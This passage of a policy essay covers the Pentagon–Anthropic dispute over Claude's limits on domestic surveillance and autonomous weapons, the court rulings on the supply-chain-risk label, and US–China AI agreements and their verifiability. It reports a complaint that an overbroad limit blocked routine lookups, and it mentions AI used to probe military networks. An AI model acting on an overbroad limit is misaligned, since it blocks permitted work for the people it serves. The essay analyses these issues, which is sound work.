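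The remark suggests that if the PLA had an unrestricted copy of Claude, American forces that obeyed Anthropic's terms would be allowed to do less with an American product than their enemy could. But the argument doesn't depend on copying, because the PLA can also use DeepSeek without Anthropic's restrictions. For this argument, a particular limit matters only if it stops American forces from doing something that would help them.

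Some Chinese commentators also linked the two disputes. Anthropic accused the three Chinese developers of distillation on 23 February, the day Hegseth summoned its leaders to the Pentagon. According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr called the accusation a lobbying document timed to help Anthropic in the contract talks. The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic intended this, and any such plan failed.

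### Surveillance of a country's own citizens

A limit on mass surveillance protects citizens from their own government, so an American limit would be worth just as much if China's government ignored it. If police in Chengdu used a copy of Claude to compile a file on every resident, Americans would gain nothing from the Pentagon doing the same to residents of Chicago, and the Chinese police would lose nothing.

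Amodei worries that AI can combine scattered, harmless pieces of data into a full picture of any person's life. He says the law hasn't caught up, because the government can buy much of the data. Michael told Pirate Wires that domestic surveillance isn't the Pentagon's business and that he doesn't want people's privacy invaded. If that's right, a well-drafted limit on domestic surveillance should barely restrict the military.

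China would be relevant to the limit on domestic mass surveillance if such surveillance helped catch Chinese spies in the United States. Anyone who makes that argument has to show that watching everybody catches spies whom investigators would otherwise miss, and that catching them is worth the loss of privacy. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners, so the limit doesn't protect people in China.

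Michael also had a practical complaint. On the podcast, he said Anthropic's limit on bulk collection of public information was worded so that looking up one person's LinkedIn profile would have violated it, and that the two sides then began rewriting it. A badly drafted limit can obstruct ordinary work, but the remedy is to redraft it, which has nothing to do with how China treats its citizens.

### Autonomous weapons

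A limit on autonomous weapons is different, because the two sides' weapons may fight each other. In one of Michael's examples, the United States has 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator can't tell the missile from a decoy in time. In another, hundreds of drones attack a base while the soldiers are asleep.

If an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, they can approve nine in 90 seconds. If 100 drones are coming, most will get through unless the operator can approve many shots at once or let the system choose its own targets. An enemy that knows about this limit can also send more drones than the operator can handle. People would then die because of the limit, and more would die if the enemy's own weapons didn't wait for human approval.

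But Michael's examples don't show that Anthropic's limit would have caused such a defeat. He says the company offered exceptions for both the missile and the drones. He objected to having to ask for them. According to Michael, Amodei told him to call whenever he needed another exception. Anthropic has called that account "patently false". Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dates the exchange to early December 2025 and reports that Amodei's answer outraged Michael.

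Shooting down a missile is also much less risky than choosing people to attack. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael says that an autonomous counterattack on a missile in space would carry little risk, and that the military is developing different procedures for different levels of danger. A limit could similarly allow automatic defence against missiles and drones but require a person to approve attacks on people. This would avoid much of the disadvantage in Michael's examples.

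Anthropic set its limit mainly because it considers today's models too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons. If it is right, Chinese forces that used such weapons first might hit the wrong targets, including their own troops, and the United States would gain little by imitating them. This argument weakens as models improve. Michael seems to accept that the technology isn't fully ready, since he told the podcast that "someday it'll be real" and that only early versions exist.

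Anyone who wants to drop the limit because of China therefore has to show that autonomous weapons work well enough to help, that China will use them, and that the military gain outweighs the danger of mistakes. A military could also keep the limit for most weapons and drop it only where speed decides the outcome.

The disadvantage to the Pentagon also depends on how many American companies impose the limit. OpenAI's agreement reportedly also bars its models from directing fully autonomous weapons, as Rosen notes, but Google and xAI have agreed to all lawful uses. As long as the Pentagon can buy from those two, Anthropic's limit deprives it only of whatever advantage Claude has over the best model sold without such a limit. A law or treaty banning such weapons would put the Pentagon at a greater disadvantage if China ignored it, because the Pentagon couldn't turn to another supplier.

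### Where the dispute stands

In March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. This allowed the government to stop its contractors from using Claude. The label had previously been for companies tied to foreign adversaries, such as China's Huawei.

Anthropic challenged both designations and won one case on 27 August, when a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. The Pentagon can still choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

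On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was installed. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The ruling is about the military's dependence on a supplier it doesn't trust, and it doesn't decide whether the two limits are wise.

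Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

That same day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that the company forbids using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans are much broader than the two limits the court described. Michael may have been thinking of Anthropic's standard policy, which could apply to weapons manufacturers that buy Claude commercially.

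The government hasn't fully enforced its own ban. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, an August New York Times article carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that nearly all the military systems that once used Claude had switched to other models. But the Air Force told its contractors in July to remove Anthropic's products, then said a month later that they could wait. The National Security Agency was still testing Mythos to find weaknesses in American military networks and to look for ways into foreign ones.

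A former senior official told the newspaper that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". Critics often make the same objection to limits like Anthropic's, but here the threat to American capabilities came from the government's own ban. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, similarly warned in Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026) that the dispute could reduce the American military's advantage in experience if it made the best AI harder to get.

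### Whether China would keep an agreement

A government that ignores a foreign company's contract might still keep an agreement it had signed, if keeping it served its interests. China never agreed to Anthropic's rules, and its Commerce Ministry considers such terms unfair, so breaking those rules would not necessarily make it pointless to negotiate with China.

People who want an agreement have to show that both countries would be better off if both accepted limits. They also have to show either that each country could detect cheating by the other or that neither would lose much from it.

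China shows signs of interest in an international agreement on AI. The New York Times reports that some Chinese officials have privately discussed forms of arms control for AI, although nobody knows how it might work. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told the newspaper that China seems more willing to talk about AI than about nuclear weapons or missile defence. He thinks Chinese officials see a gap in capability that may favour the United States.

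If Medeiros is right, denying access could help negotiations by preserving the American lead, while copying could close the gap and make China less interested in limits. But restrictions can damage the relationship that negotiators depend on. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips three days before Trump and Xi met in November. Two Chinese ministries objected to the rule, but the presidents still discussed AI.

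### What governments have agreed so far

The State Department has concentrated on warning other governments. In a cable on 24 April, it told its diplomats worldwide to raise the copying of American models with their host governments, and it sent a separate message to Beijing. According to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026), the department wanted to explain the risks of using models distilled from American ones and prepare for possible further action. The cable repeated the White House's claim that the copiers strip out security protocols.

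The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this case harder to argue abroad. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic drop its own restrictions. According to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, Chinese commentators argue that nobody can trust American AI if the government can force companies to hand it over. Americans usually make that argument about Chinese companies. But an important difference is that Anthropic refused, sued the government and won one of its cases.

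The United States and China have also negotiated directly. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that competition between the countries wouldn't affect this.

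The Chinese account is less specific. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also told the summit he opposed global regulation that could hold AI back.

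Bessent described the agreement on CNBC on 20 November, the same day Michael criticised Anthropic on that channel. In talks with China, the Trump administration had apparently accepted a principle close to one of the Anthropic limits it had rejected. This is consistent with Michael's view that governments should set military policy, but harder to reconcile with the idea that competition with China rules out such limits. The agreement may be narrower than Anthropic's limit, though, since Bessent spoke of launching major operations, which might not include shooting down a missile.

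On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither the United States nor China signed. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

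On 21 November, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* reports that experts have two years to write a text. The governments haven't decided whether the text will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower process leading to a non-binding agreement.

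### What anyone could check

None of these initiatives includes a way to inspect a model on a Chinese military network, but they could still provide some information about copying or misuse.

| Initiative | What it could show about copied or misused models |
|---|---|
| State Department warnings | Other governments could test a suspect model's abilities and refusals, but they would need American companies' records to establish who copied what |
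| US-China incident channel | Whatever either government chooses to report or admit |
| Trump-Xi agreement on human involvement | Nothing about copying; checking military use would require access to command systems |
| Paris Call | Signatories could warn one another about theft or misuse of their own models |
| Geneva talks | Nothing yet; future rules could cover a weapon's behaviour whatever model it used |

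The agreement on human involvement would be especially hard to check. From outside, a drone that waits for an officer's approval can look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the need for approval overnight. Inspectors could ask for records of who approved each attack, but neither military would readily show them to the other. An agreement on large training runs would be easier to check, because data centres and advanced chips are harder to hide than a software change.

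Countries may obey some limits on AI even when nobody can check whether they do. Neither Xi nor Trump would want a machine to start a war without his permission, so each has a reason to keep humans involved in major decisions even if the other cheats. The same reasoning applies to keeping AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons, a risk that China's voluntary guidance already covers. The reasoning is much weaker for limits on battlefield drones, because a government that secretly let its drones choose their own targets might win a battle it would otherwise lose.
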